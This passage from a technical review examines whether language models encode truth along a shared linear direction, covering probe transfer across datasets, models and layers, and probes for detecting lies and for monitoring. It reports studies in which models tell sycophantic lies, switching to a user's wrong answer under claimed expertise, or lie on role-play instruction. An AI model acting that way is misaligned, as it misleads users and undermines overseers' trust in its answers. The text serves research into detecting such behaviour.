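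Probes transferred between the general-knowledge datasets but mostly failed to transfer between other pairs. The cosine between the probes' directions was below 0.5 for most pairs of datasets, but above 0.7 for Natural Questions and TriviaQA, two general-knowledge datasets whose probes transferred well. Across all pairs, probes with more similar directions tended to transfer better, with a correlation of 0.59 between cosine and transfer performance.

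Azizian and colleagues also trained sparse probes, using a penalty that sets most weights to exactly zero. These were as accurate as the ordinary probes, but most pairs had less than 15% of their non-zero weights in common. This suggests that the probes use different coordinates, but even two sparse probes with no coordinates in common could detect the same signal. When several coordinates carry the same signal, the penalty tends to keep one and drop the others, and small differences between datasets can determine which one it keeps.

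Training on six of the datasets and testing on the seventh didn't solve the problem, and neither did a more flexible probe that could send different inputs to different networks among 16 small ones. Azizian and colleagues then used the seventh dataset's labels to search for the weighted sum of the other six directions that worked best on it. That sum still did worse than a probe trained directly on the seventh dataset. They conclude that the models have several "geometries of truth" that can't be reconciled.

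Some of this evidence is compatible with a shared direction. Truth might shift activations partly along a direction shared by all seven tasks and partly along a direction specific to each task. No combination of the other six probes could then capture the part specific to the seventh task, so even the best combination would do worse than that task's own probe.

Adding up the weights of all seven probes worked about as well as training one probe on everything. Azizian and colleagues take this as a sign that the directions are nearly perpendicular, because overlapping ones would interfere destructively. But adding directions cancels the signal only if they partly oppose each other. Identical directions, for example, would add up to the same direction and work just as well.

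These probes also predict something different from the truth of a given statement. A model that answers wrongly may lack the information needed to answer correctly, and then its activations might reflect only its uncertainty. Signs of uncertainty could well differ between arithmetic and biology, even if the model represents the truth of simple statements the same way in both.

This failure makes it harder to filter out wrong answers on a new task. Azizian and colleagues tried to set a cut-off that would accept at most 30% of wrong answers on an unseen task. With ordinary probes, the cut-off accepted 34% on average, and at least 69% in a fifth of cases. A calibration method designed for several tasks reduced the average to 9%, but accepted only 24% of the correct answers.

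### Low cosines with good transfer

In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) likewise conclude that models represent different kinds of correctness in nearly independent subspaces. They gave models questions with proposed answers and, for each question, subtracted the average activation for the wrong answers from the activation for the right one. They averaged these differences over 50 questions to get one direction for each dataset. The datasets were school science questions (ARC), high-school biology questions (part of the MMLU exam collection) and TruthfulQA. Across five models, no cosine between two datasets' directions was above 0.31, and in three of the models every cosine was below 0.16 in absolute value.

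Their transfer results complicate this conclusion. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the science and biology directions had a cosine below 0.16. Yet choosing answers with the science direction instead of the model's probabilities raised accuracy by 24.3 percentage points on science questions and 20.4 points on biology questions. The direction fitted to biology gave no improvement. Armstrong and colleagues attribute this to the small biology set, which provided only 10 to 30 questions, some of them borderline. If the biology direction is mostly noise, its low cosine with the science direction doesn't show that the model represents correctness differently in the two subjects.

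On TruthfulQA, however, the science direction raised accuracy by only 5 to 13 points in the three smaller models, compared with 38 to 45 points for a direction fitted to TruthfulQA. The size of the biology set can't explain a gap this large. The gap could reflect a distinct kind of truthfulness, or something else that right answers to TruthfulQA have in common, such as cautious phrasing.

### Training on many datasets

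*The Confidence Manifold*, by Cho and colleagues, measured how badly probes trained on one dataset do on others, and how training on more datasets changes the results. They trained probes on TruthfulQA and tested them on SciQ (science questions), CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) and FEVER (claims to check). For the last column of the table, they instead trained on three of the four datasets and tested on the fourth. The last two columns show AUROCs averaged over SciQ, CommonsenseQA and FEVER.

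| Model | Tested on TruthfulQA itself | Trained on TruthfulQA only | Trained on three other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.75 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.92 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.85 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.97 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.91 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.93 | 0.39 | 0.81 |

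A probe for misconceptions thus performs close to chance on other questions, and below chance in Mistral-7B. Probes trained on three datasets did much better on an unseen one, except in the GPT-2 models. Those models are both the smallest and the only ones without instruction tuning, so the experiment can't show whether size or the lack of tuning explains the exception.

The probes failed most clearly on HaluEval, a set of questions with correct and invented answers. Probes trained on TruthfulQA had AUROCs of 0.18 to 0.47 there, while probes trained on HaluEval itself reached 0.99. The two directions had an absolute cosine of 0.08. Cho and colleagues conclude that the signal was present but lay along a different direction. The AUROC of 0.99 could also come from a quirk in how the invented answers were phrased. A baseline that uses only the wording would help to detect this.

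*On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) extended the same approach by training probes on more than 40 datasets. Ying and colleagues report that probes trained on a single dataset lost about 25% in accuracy on unfamiliar data, while probes trained on all the datasets transferred reliably across tasks.

A simple model shows why many datasets could help. Suppose that in dataset $i$, truth shifts activations by $\pm(g + a_i)$, where $g$ is shared by all datasets and $a_i$ is specific to one. Let all these vectors have length one and be perpendicular to each other. A mass-mean direction fitted to $n$ equally large datasets is then proportional to

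$$g + \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i.$$

The specific parts average out as $n$ grows, while $g$ stays. On a new dataset, truth shifts the score by $1/\sqrt{1+1/n}$ if the direction is scaled to length one. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 in every direction, accuracy on the new dataset is 92% after training on one dataset, 96% after three and 98% after forty. A probe trained on the new dataset itself would reach 99.8%, because it could also use that dataset's specific part. So a probe trained on other datasets can do worse than a dataset's own probe even if every dataset contains a shared direction. In this model, the directions found on two different datasets have a cosine similarity of only 0.5.

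### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

Ying and colleagues built datasets for five kinds of truth to test their "truthfulness spectrum hypothesis", that general and specific truth directions coexist.

| Kind of truth | Example of a true or honest statement |
|---|---|
| Definitional | A triangle has three sides. |
| Empirical | Paris is the capital of France. |
| Logical | 99 < 100. |
| Fictional | Peter Pan can fly. |
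| Ethical | Calling an unacceptable action wrong. |

Each of the first four sets has about 1,200 statements. The language model Gemini 3 Pro wrote these and their false versions, and the researchers removed poor or ambiguous ones. The false versions vary in form to make simple cues less useful. Some insert "not", while others change a number or a name. The ethical set comes from an existing collection of short descriptions of behaviour.

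They also built two datasets of lies. For sycophantic lying, they first asked the model science and mathematics questions without pressure to get its own answers. Then they asked again, with an introduction in which the user claims to be an expert and names an answer. If the model switches to the user's answer, this counts as a lie. In the matching honest example, the user names the answer the model had already given. The model agrees with the user in both cases, so agreement alone can't distinguish the lies from the honest answers. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct switched to the user's answer on 8.5% of questions.

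In expectation-inverted lying, the user tells the model to pretend to be a dishonest person making statements about the world. False statements follow this instruction, so Ying and colleagues label them honest and label true statements as lies.

On Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, every probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on its own kind of data. Probes for any of the five kinds of truth also worked well on the other four, and on some existing tests of deception, such as a scenario about concealing insider trading. But they failed on both kinds of lying, with AUROCs of about 0.55. A probe trained on expectation-inverted lies had an AUROC of about 0.28 on the five kinds of truth. A result below 0.5 makes sense because that probe was trained on true statements labeled as lies.

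A single probe trained on all the datasets did about as well on each one as the best specialised probe. Ying and colleagues conclude that a general direction exists and that training on one kind of data had failed to find it.

### Removing one kind of truth

Ying and colleagues used LEACE to erase the linear information about one kind of truth from the activations, then trained new probes on the other kinds. These probes were still perfect on their own data, so they didn't need the erased information. Every probe fell to chance on the erased kind, as the theorem behind LEACE leads us to expect. More informatively, probes still transferred to some of the remaining kinds but failed completely on others, and which ones failed depended on both the erased kind and the training data. This suggests that kinds of truth share some directions with each other, but don't all share the same ones.

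INLP repeatedly trains a probe and removes its direction. A modified version found both directions shared by all the datasets and directions specific to one. It started with probes trained on all the datasets together, and the first direction had accuracies from 85% on logical statements to 100% on insider trading. After removing five such directions, it removed others that smaller groups of datasets shared, then trained probes on each dataset separately. These last directions were still accurate on their own dataset but mostly close to chance on the others.

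A direction that works on only one dataset could reflect how Gemini wrote that dataset's false statements rather than a special kind of truth. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that the generated data may contain such cues. Text classifiers like Garg's could show how well the wording alone predicts whether a statement is true.

In the earlier steering comparison on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, most of the specific directions slightly widened the gap in log probability between right and wrong answers, while the general one narrowed it. When the model already strongly favoured the right answer, the gap changed by about +0.10 with those specific directions and −0.11 with the general one. Steering had almost no effect when the model favoured the wrong answer. The helpful directions made wrong answers less probable without changing the probability of right ones.

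The specific directions therefore steered better, but they may not do so for every kind of behaviour. The test questions were all factual, which suits directions fitted to factual statements. The general direction also had to separate sycophantic lies from honest answers. The sycophancy-specific direction did even more harm on these questions than the general one.

### Base models and chat models

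Probes trained on other kinds of statements detect sycophantic lies better in base models, which have only been pretrained, than in chat models. Ying and colleagues trained probes on definitional, empirical, logical and fictional statements and tested them on sycophantic lies. The AUROC was 0.74 in the base versions of both Llama 70B and Llama 8B, but fell to 0.62 in the chat version of the 70B model and 0.59 in that of the 8B model. The probes' directions were also less similar in the chat versions, though in the Qwen 2.5 models this was true only with a stronger penalty.

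Ying and colleagues suggest that this change in geometry may explain why chat models are more sycophantic than base models. The experiments show only that the two changes occur together. To test the explanation, researchers would need to restore the earlier geometry in a chat model and check whether the model gives in to users less often. Even in base models, 0.74 is too low for reliable detection, so a detector for sycophantic lies would still need examples of them.

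### Layers, tasks and instructions

A probe may also fail to transfer because the experimenter chose the wrong layer, and high accuracy on the training family doesn't identify the layers where a direction will transfer. Poulis and colleagues trained a logistic-regression probe at each layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The probes were nearly perfect on simple city statements from layer 4 onwards, but between layers 4 and 10 their AUROC on negated city statements was close to 0. The probes in the middle layers worked on both.

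Poulis and colleagues explain this by measuring how much of the truth-related variation lies along the general and polarity-sensitive directions that Bürger and colleagues proposed. At layer 7, the polarity-sensitive direction accounts for about 38% and the general one for about 10%. At layer 12, each accounts for about 33%, and in later layers the general direction dominates. Bürger and colleagues had studied layer 12 of a closely related model, so Poulis and colleagues think the two-dimensional description captures one stage of a transition across layers.

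The kind of task matters too. Poulis and colleagues compared statements that require recalling one or two facts with statements that require counting or arithmetic, such as a claim about how many of five listed cities are in Germany. For recall, true and false statements separated in the early to middle layers. For counting and arithmetic, they separated much later, and the probes' directions were less stable from layer to layer. One apparent exception was a counting task with only two cities, which gave results similar to recall, but the model could solve it by checking two facts without counting.

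No single layer was best for all the tasks. If layer 12 already represents whether a statement about a city is false, but the model doesn't finish a calculation until a later layer, a probe can't transfer from one to the other at layer 12, however similar the directions become later. This may contribute to the poor transfer between factual and mathematical questions in other studies, but it can't fully explain it, because Azizian and colleagues found failures both at the last layer and at three quarters of the model's depth.

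Instructions also change the directions. Poulis and colleagues compared statements presented alone with statements accompanied by a request to judge whether they were correct. The request changed the probes' directions significantly and could improve transfer to statements that require recalling facts. Two experimenters using the same model, layer and statements can therefore find different truth directions if they word the prompt differently.

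### A shared direction or a combination?

Ying and colleagues are right that a shared direction may exist even when a probe fails to transfer. A probe trained on one dataset uses whatever separates true from false statements there, and nothing in its training favors the part that works on other datasets. For example, probes trained only on affirmative statements can label negated statements backwards, even in models that also have a direction that works on both.

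A probe trained jointly on several datasets can be accurate on all of them even if they have no truth direction in common, so its success doesn't show that they share one. Suppose that in each of five datasets, truth shifts the activations by ±1 along a direction perpendicular to those of the other four. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.2 in every direction, a probe that adds up the five directions is 98.7% accurate on each dataset. It would do no better than chance on a sixth dataset whose direction is perpendicular to all five.

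The same reasoning applies to directions that work on some kinds of statement but not others. Let $\delta_i$ be the difference between the average true and false activations in dataset $i$. If none of these differences is a weighted sum of the others, the experimenter can choose any value for each $w \cdot \delta_i$, such as 1 for three datasets and 0 for the rest, and some direction $w$ will produce those values. This condition is easy to meet with a handful of datasets and 8,192 dimensions. Directions at every level of generality would therefore exist even if the model had no shared representation of truth. The experiments also show that these directions are accurate, which depends on how much the activations vary along them for reasons other than truth.

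Expectation-inverted lying shows that a joint probe sometimes has to combine different signals. If truth shifted activations along the same direction $u$ whether or not the prompt asked the model to play a dishonest person, no linear probe could score true statements higher under the ordinary prompt and lower under the dishonest one. But if truth shifts activations along $u$ under the ordinary prompt and along a perpendicular direction $v$ under the dishonest one, the probe $u - v$ works on both. It would look like a general honesty direction, though it only subtracts one signal from the other. The model might instead represent honesty relative to the instructions, and the probe's accuracy can't distinguish these possibilities. Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction may combine specific ones, which would fit its failure to steer the model towards right answers.

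Testing a probe on a kind of data it wasn't trained on is more informative, because a mere combination of unrelated directions should fail there. Such tests give good evidence that plain statements share something. Probes trained on number comparisons work on translations, and probes trained on any of the five kinds of truth work on the others. Cho and colleagues' results on left-out datasets suggest the same for questions with proposed answers, although some of the improvement could come from a training dataset that happens to resemble the test set. For a model's own answers, Azizian and colleagues' results suggest that the shared part is small outside similar tasks. It also appears to be small for sycophantic lies in chat models, where probes for factual truth reached only 0.59 and 0.62. The joint probe's much better performance on those lies must therefore come mainly from the examples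 of sycophancy in its training data.

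## Do different language models share a truth direction?

A probe trained on one language model often works on another if both models' activations are expressed in shared coordinates. Truth directions for different topics are also arranged similarly across many small models. The evidence that models share one truth direction is weaker. The best transfer results are about which answer to a question is correct, not whether a statement is true, and transfer fails for some models even though their activations contain the relevant information.

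### Why the angle between two models' directions means little

Suppose we rotate all of a model's activations by the same rotation matrix $Q$, so that each activation $h$ becomes $Qh$, and do the same to a probe's direction $w$. Every statement keeps its score, because

$$(Qw)\cdot(Qh) = w\cdot h.$$

The rotation preserves all the information in the activations but changes almost every direction. For example, if truth lies along $(1, 0)$ in one model, it lies along $(0, 1)$ in a copy whose activations are rotated by 90 degrees, and the cosine between the two directions is 0.

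We have no reason to expect two independently trained models to use the same coordinates. In thousands of dimensions, a random rotation makes a direction almost perpendicular to the original. The cosine between two models' truth directions should therefore be near zero whether or not they represent truth in the same way.

So the claim that models "share" a truth direction must mean something else. It might mean only that the same method, such as taking a difference of means, finds a working direction in each model. A stronger version is that a probe fitted to one model works on another after researchers align the two activation spaces. The claim could also be about how the truth directions within each model relate to each other. For instance, in every model, the direction for statements about languages might be close to the one for countries and far from the one for sports. Researchers can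 check this without any alignment, because rotating a model's activations doesn't change the angles between its directions.

### The same recipe in many models

There is good evidence that the same method can find a truth direction in many models. Bürger and colleagues found the same two-dimensional structure in models from the Llama, Gemma and Mistral families. However, Bao and colleagues suggest that weaker models such as Llama-2-7B may have no consistent truth direction.

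*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* applies its method to 14 models from six families, all with fewer than 4 billion parameters. On 250 pairs of statements from CounterFact, the AUROC of the resulting axis ranged from 0.62 in OLMo-2-1B to 0.88 in the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B. The best layer was between 36% and 63% of the way through the model, so the method has to include a search for the best layer in each model.

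Two models could pass this test and still organise their knowledge very differently, because the test requires only that each model's activations separate true from false along some direction.

### Anchors as shared coordinates

Relative representations avoid the problem of mismatched coordinates by describing each text by how similar it is to a fixed set of other texts, called anchors. Every model reads the same anchors $a_1, \dots, a_k$. A text $x$ then has the coordinates

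$$r_i(x) = \arccos\frac{h(x)\cdot h(a_i)}{\lVert h(x)\rVert\,\lVert h(a_i)\rVert}, \qquad i = 1,\dots,k,$$

which are the angles between its activation and those of the anchors. In two dimensions, suppose a text's activation points at 20 degrees and two anchors point at 0 and 60 degrees. Its coordinates are 20 and 40. If we rotate everything by 90 degrees, the three activations point at 110, 90 and 150 degrees, and the coordinates are still 20 and 40.

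The number of coordinates equals the number of anchors, so the method also works for models whose activations have different numbers of dimensions. It does not correct for every difference between models, because stretching some dimensions or adding a constant vector to all activations would change the angles. A probe can therefore transfer only if the two models arrange texts in similar ways.

In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) tested whether a probe trained on one language model works on others. They used six instruction-tuned models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and gave them multiple-choice questions with two or four options from TruthfulQA, SciQ and MMLU. For each question, they joined the activations from all layers at the last token before the answer into one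 vector, and computed the angles between that vector and the vectors for 300 anchor questions. They trained a logistic-regression probe to predict the correct option from one model's angles, then applied it unchanged to the other models.

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct have the same number of layers and activations of the same length, so a probe trained on raw activations from one model can run on the other. These raw probes performed at chance, with an average AUROC of 0.48, while anchored probes averaged 0.94. Both averages include probes that predict the correct option and probes that predict which option the model will choose. For the correct option alone, the averages were 0.44 and 0.89.

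Individual raw results ranged from 0.20 to 0.70. When two groups of activations are well separated, even an unrelated direction can score one group mostly above the other, and chance determines which group scores higher. The low values therefore don't mean that truth points the opposite way in the other model.

The table shows the average AUROC for predicting the correct option across all six models.

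| Questions | Anchored probe from the same model | Anchored probe from another model |
|---|---|---|
| SciQ, two options | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| SciQ, four options | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| MMLU, two options | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| MMLU, four options | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| TruthfulQA, two options | 0.89 | 0.73 |
| TruthfulQA, four options | 0.84 | 0.74 |

Much of the gap on two-option TruthfulQA comes from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Probes from the other five models averaged an AUROC of 0.46 on its activations, even though a probe trained on those activations worked well.

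### Truth or the model's next answer?

A probe that predicts the correct option may detect which letter the model is about to choose rather than which option is true. The six models answered 96% of the two-option SciQ questions and 87% of the MMLU ones correctly, so a probe for the model's choice would usually identify the correct option too. Such probes transferred almost perfectly between models, with AUROCs of at least 0.98 when Bakker and Louizos used the other models to select the best source.

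This could explain the failure on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which answered only 56% of the two-option TruthfulQA questions correctly, so its next answer is a poor guide to which option is right. It would also explain why a model's accuracy is so closely related to how easily probes transfer to it, with a rank correlation of 0.98 over 36 combinations of model and question set.

The success of the model's own probe shows that the activations distinguish correct options from incorrect ones even on many questions that the model gets wrong. This extra information did not transfer, and it may be closer to what we mean by truth. But the probe might also have learned something about how TruthfulQA words its correct answers.

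A comparison of Llama models of different sizes on MMLU had a similar result. A probe from the 1B model reached an AUROC of 0.95 on the 70B model, almost as high as the 70B model's own probe (0.96). But the 70B model's probe reached only 0.51 on the 1B model, compared with 0.68 for the 1B model's own probe. A probe can therefore transfer from one model to another without transfer working in reverse, so a single successful transfer doesn't establish that two models represent truth in the same way.

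Model family mattered less for these questions. Probes from the original six models reached average AUROCs of 0.90 to 0.94 on OLMo-3-7B, Gemma-3-12B and GPT-OSS-20B, which are from other families. Transfer to GPT-OSS-20B failed when the task was instead to predict from the first 128 tokens of a mathematical solution whether its final answer would be right. Probes from other models had an AUROC of 0.52 on this task, compared with about 0.79 for GPT-OSS-20B's own probe.

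Bakker and Louizos also tested whether models arrange the anchors similarly. In an experiment on unsafe replies, they hid which anchor was which and tried to match anchors between models using only the distances among them. They matched 20.7% correctly, compared with 0.16% by chance. Models thus seem to arrange texts similarly in general, and this similarity might help a probe for almost any property of a text.

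### Instructed lies

*Rift* (Nyoma, 2026) used 48 anchors to transfer lie-detection probes between Qwen2.5-1.5B, Phi-3-mini and SmolLM2-1.7B. The models lied because a role-play prompt told them to. Probes trained on one model had an average AUROC of 0.93 on the others.

The prompts for lies were longer than those for honest answers, so the probes might have detected the prompt rather than the lie. When Nyoma padded the honest prompts to the same length, transfer between Qwen and SmolLM2 still worked (AUROC 0.87 to 0.90), but transfers involving Phi-3 failed or reversed. From Qwen to Phi-3, AUROC fell from 0.96 to nearly 0. Nyoma found that the padding affects Phi-3 unusually strongly, but did not resolve this case. The results are about models following an instruction to lie, and a model could represent that instruction without representing whether each statement is true.

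### Models with a common ancestor

Comparison is easier between a model and its fine-tuned versions. Fine-tuning starts from the original model's weights and usually changes them only a little, so the fine-tuned version largely keeps the same coordinates.

In *The Truth Stays in the Family*, Choi, Choi and colleagues (2026) studied this question in individual attention heads, the parts of a layer that bring in information from earlier tokens. They gave models a passage, a question and an answer that was either faithful to the passage or made up. For each head, they trained a linear probe to distinguish the two kinds of answer and used the probe's accuracy as the head's "Truth Score". They then correlated the scores of corresponding heads in different models.

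| Models compared | Correlation of Truth Scores |
|---|---|
| Base model and descendants that also read images, similar data | 0.77 to 0.98 |
| Vicuna-7B and its descendants, different data | 0.51 to 0.64 |
| Vicuna-7B and the unrelated Mistral-7B | 0.04 to 0.08 |

The attention weights follow the same pattern. By Choi and colleagues' measure, the average difference in weights was about 0.03 between Vicuna-7B and its descendants and 1.01 between Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B.

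These correlations show which heads contain a signal but not its direction, since two heads could have the same score and completely different probe directions. The low correlation with Mistral-7B is also hard to interpret, because the numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary. If we shuffled the heads in each layer of a model and rearranged its weights to match, the model would behave exactly as before, but its Truth Scores would no longer match the original's head by head.

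Choi and colleagues then tried to align the two unrelated models. They used orthogonal Procrustes alignment, which finds the rotation (possibly with a reflection) that brings one set of vectors as close as possible to another. Let the rows of $X_A$ and $X_B$ be the probe directions of corresponding heads, after centring and scaling to length one. The best rotation is

$$R = UV^\top, \qquad \text{where } X_A^\top X_B = U\Sigma V^\top$$

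is the singular value decomposition. They rotated Vicuna's probes, tested them on Mistral's heads and correlated the resulting scores with Mistral's own. The correlation rose from 0.10 before alignment to 0.31 after it, still far below the values within a family.

Choi and colleagues conclude that the two models partly share this kind of truthfulness but represent it in different coordinates. The increase in correlation is weak evidence for that. The correlation could be too high because the alignment uses Mistral's own probes, which already contain information from labelled Mistral data, and is evaluated on the same heads. It could also be too low because the method still pairs heads by their arbitrary numbers. Repeating the alignment with randomly paired heads would show how much of the increase comes from the fitting itself.

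### The arrangement of topic directions

*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* compares models by how the truth directions within each one relate to each other. It divides CounterFact into 33 kinds of fact, such as a person's mother tongue, a product's manufacturer or an athlete's position, and fits a separate truth axis to each kind from 60 pairs of statements. It then computes the cosine between every two axes, which gives 528 values for each model, and correlates these values between two models.

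If all 528 cosines were identical in two models, a single rotation, possibly with a reflection, could map every axis in one model onto its counterpart in the other. A high correlation between the two sets of cosines does not guarantee this. Suppose the pairwise cosines between three axes are 0.8, 0.3 and 0.2 in one model and 0.6, 0.1 and 0.0 in another. The correlation is exactly 1 because every cosine is 0.2 lower in the second model, but no rotation can match the axes because the angles between them differ.

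Sampling noise in the axes lowers the correlation between models, just as it limits how similar two methods' directions can appear. To correct for this, the study rebuilds each model's table four times, each from a new random sample. The average correlation between these four tables is the model's reliability, $r$. If the noise is independent, dividing the observed correlation between models $A$ and $B$ by the noise ceiling, $\sqrt{r_A r_B}$, estimates the true correlation. For example, reliabilities of 0.80 and 0.90 give a ceiling of 0.85, so an observed correlation of 0.68 is corrected to 0.80. This calculation doesn't need the Spearman–Brown formula because each sample is full-sized.

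Two models given the same sample of statements would share some noise, so the main results compare tables from different samples. The results also exclude kinds of fact for which either model's axis has an AUROC of 0.6 or less, because such an axis would be mostly noise. In OLMo-2-1B, only 13 of the 33 kinds remained.

The 14 models form 91 pairs, and the correlation was positive for every pair. The corrected average was 0.80, and the range was 0.49 to 0.98. The average was 0.86 for pairs from the same family and 0.79 for pairs from different families. The paper reports this difference as 3.8 standard errors, but each model appears in 13 pairs, so the pairs are not independent and the true uncertainty is probably larger.

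A shared teacher doesn't seem to explain the agreement. Some of the models learned partly from the outputs of a larger "teacher" model, and the study predicted that this would make them more similar to the others. But TinyLlama-1.1B and OLMo-2-1B, which were trained without a teacher, ranked fifth and seventh of the 14 by average agreement, ahead of Gemma-2-2B and both Llama 3.2 models.

Instruction tuning changed the arrangement more in Gemma-2-2B than in Qwen2.5-3B. The corrected correlation between the original model and its instruction-tuned version was 0.88 for Gemma and 0.98 for Qwen. Of all the models, the instruction-tuned Gemma agreed least with the others.

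### Shared truth or shared word meanings?

Models might also agree on the arrangement because they represent the meanings of words similarly. Three of the kinds of fact are about languages: a person's mother tongue, the languages a person speaks and a country's official language. The true and false statements of these facts differ in words such as "French" and "Russian". If the activation at the full stop contains information about the preceding word, the axes for these three kinds could be close to each other in every model for reasons unrelated to truth.

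*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* tests for an effect of wording by repeating the comparison at an early layer, where the average correlation between models was only 0.03. This shows that the arrangement develops as the model processes the sentence. But information about the preceding word may also take several layers to reach the full stop, so the test doesn't rule out an effect of word meanings.

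The paper also reports that all 528 cosines equal 1 before the first layer. This is not evidence about the arrangement, because the full stop has the same activation in every sentence at that stage, so there is no difference between true and false statements from which to compute an axis.

When the full stop is left out, so that the axis comes from the word that makes the sentence true or false, the truth axis for all the facts together turns by about 62 degrees. The arrangement of the separate axes changes much less, with a correlation of 0.78 between the two versions. The paper takes this as a sign that the arrangement is robust. But the result could also arise because word meanings determine much of the arrangement, since they should have a strong effect at the word itself.

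Researchers could separate these explanations by making a table of cosines for the words alone, without true or false statements, and testing whether the models' truth axes still agree after accounting for those cosines.

### Why independently trained models might converge

Different models learn from similar text, which may lead them to represent truth in similar ways. True statements often appear together, as in an encyclopedia, and a text with one false statement may well contain others. A model that tracks whether earlier statements were true can better predict whether the next one will be true.

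*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) analyses how a simplified model learns from true and false sequences. There are $N$ subjects, each with one correct attribute. True sequences pair a subject with that attribute, and false ones pair it with a random one. Let $e_x$ be the vector for subject $x$, $u_{g(x)}$ the vector for its correct attribute and $\eta$ the learning rate. In the paper's derivation, true sequences contribute approximately

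$$\frac{\eta}{2\sqrt2\,N}\sum_{x}\big(u_{g(x)} - e_x\big)\,e_x^\top$$

to a step of training. Multiplying this matrix by a subject's vector gives a multiple of $u_{g(x)} - e_x$, so the model begins to recall the correct attribute when it reads the subject. In false sequences, the random attributes largely cancel out, and each entry of their contribution is smaller by a factor of about $N$. The model can therefore learn the facts from text that also contains falsehoods.

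A simplified example shows how recalling facts could produce a single direction for truth. Suppose the activation at the end of a statement is the sum of the recalled attribute, the stated attribute and a component $c$ that is the same for every statement. Each has length one, and any two that differ are perpendicular. In a true statement, the two attributes are the same, so the sum has length $\sqrt{2^2 + 1^2} = \sqrt5$. In a false one, they differ, so the sum has length $\sqrt3$. Language models normally rescale activations to a standard length before a layer processes them. If we divide each sum by its length, the component along $c$ becomes 0.45 for true statements and 0.58 for false ones. The direction of $c$ then separates true from false statements for every subject, even though $c$ contained no information about truth.

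This example doesn't determine where $c$ points, and random differences in the initial weights could change its direction. Training on similar text could therefore give every model a truth direction without making the directions comparable in any other way. This would explain why the same method works in many models, but not why the axes for different topics are arranged similarly across models.

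### Retraining a model with another seed

Models from different companies differ in size, design and training data. Researchers can isolate the effect of chance by training the same model several times with different random seeds. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) provides ten training runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. The seed changes both the initial weights and the order of the training text.

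Accuracy was mostly consistent across seeds, except for two runs of the largest model that became unstable during training. Individual answers varied more. On multiple-choice questions, the runs agreed moderately with a reference run (Cohen's kappa of about 0.5), so runs with similar accuracy often disagreed about particular questions.

*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compares the next-token probabilities of models trained from five of the ten seeds. Early in training, the models became more similar as they learned how common each token is. They then diverged sharply as they began to use context. Later, the larger models slowly became more similar again, but the smallest ones did not. The models agreed more on common words and grammatical words such as "the" than on rare words and nouns. Factual statements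 depend heavily on names and nouns, so models trained from different seeds may differ more on facts than their average similarity suggests.

Neither study compares truth directions. Van der Wal and colleagues trained probes for every seed, but on seven language tasks, such as identifying parts of speech, sentiment and topic. They measured angles only between probes from successive stages of the same training run. Fehlauer and colleagues studied only the models' outputs.

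These models may also be too small for a good test. In the GPT-2 models, which are roughly similar in size, Cho and colleagues found that even probes trained on three datasets were close to chance on a fourth. If we found no matching truth directions in models this small, the reason might only be that they have no general truth direction. Van der Wal and colleagues mention another project that trained ten versions of Llama-2-7B with different seeds, but it had not released the intermediate checkpoints it analysed.

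With several runs of a sufficiently large model, researchers could apply both methods that work across families. They could transfer anchored probes between runs, using statements labelled true or false instead of answer options, and compare how the topic directions are arranged. If runs that differ only in their seed agree no better than models from different families, chance in training alone could explain the differences between families.

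## What can agreement among methods show, and what can it not show?

If several methods find the same direction in the same activations, that direction is probably not an accident of one optimiser, one random seed or one small sample. But the agreement gives little reason to think the direction tracks truth. The methods use the same statements, so any other feature that matches truth on those statements could also make them agree. To separate truth from such a feature, researchers need statements or models for which the two differ.

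### How far agreement moves the odds

Suppose there are three equally likely explanations of what a probe has found: truth, common belief (whether most people would accept the statement), or a quirk of one method. Suppose also that the probability of two methods closely agreeing is 0.90 if the explanation is truth, 0.85 if it is common belief and 0.05 if it is a quirk. When the methods do agree, Bayes' rule multiplies each explanation's starting probability by its probability of agreement, then rescales the results to add up to 100%.

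| Explanation | Before | Chance of agreement | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 33.3% | 0.90 | 50.0% |
| Common belief | 33.3% | 0.85 | 47.2% |
| Quirk of one method | 33.3% | 0.05 | 2.8% |

Agreement nearly rules out the quirk, but it barely helps us choose between truth and common belief. If we consider only those two and start with even odds, agreement raises the probability of truth to only $0.90/(0.90+0.85) = 51.4\%$.

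The figures 0.90 and 0.85 are illustrative, but the real values should also be close, because a statement like "The city of Paris is in France" is both true and commonly believed. A supervised method runs the same calculation whatever we call its labels. So agreement between two methods depends on how strongly some feature stands out in the activations, and common belief could stand out as strongly as truth.

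A direction can even be very consistent and still be the wrong one. Armstrong and colleagues built two directions from the same 50 science questions. The first pointed from the activation for a question without an answer to the activation for the question with its right answer, and the second from wrong answers to the right one. In three small models, the shifts behind the first direction were far more consistent from question to question (signal-to-noise ratios of 27 to 49, versus 8 to 10 for the second). But using the first direction to choose answers gave only 26–35% accuracy, compared with 45–67% for the second. The first direction mostly captured the presence of an answer, right or wrong.

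### Why more methods add little

Each agreement in the example multiplies the odds in favour of truth by $0.90/0.85 \approx 1.06$. Ten independent agreements would multiply them by 1.77, raising a probability of 50% to 64%.

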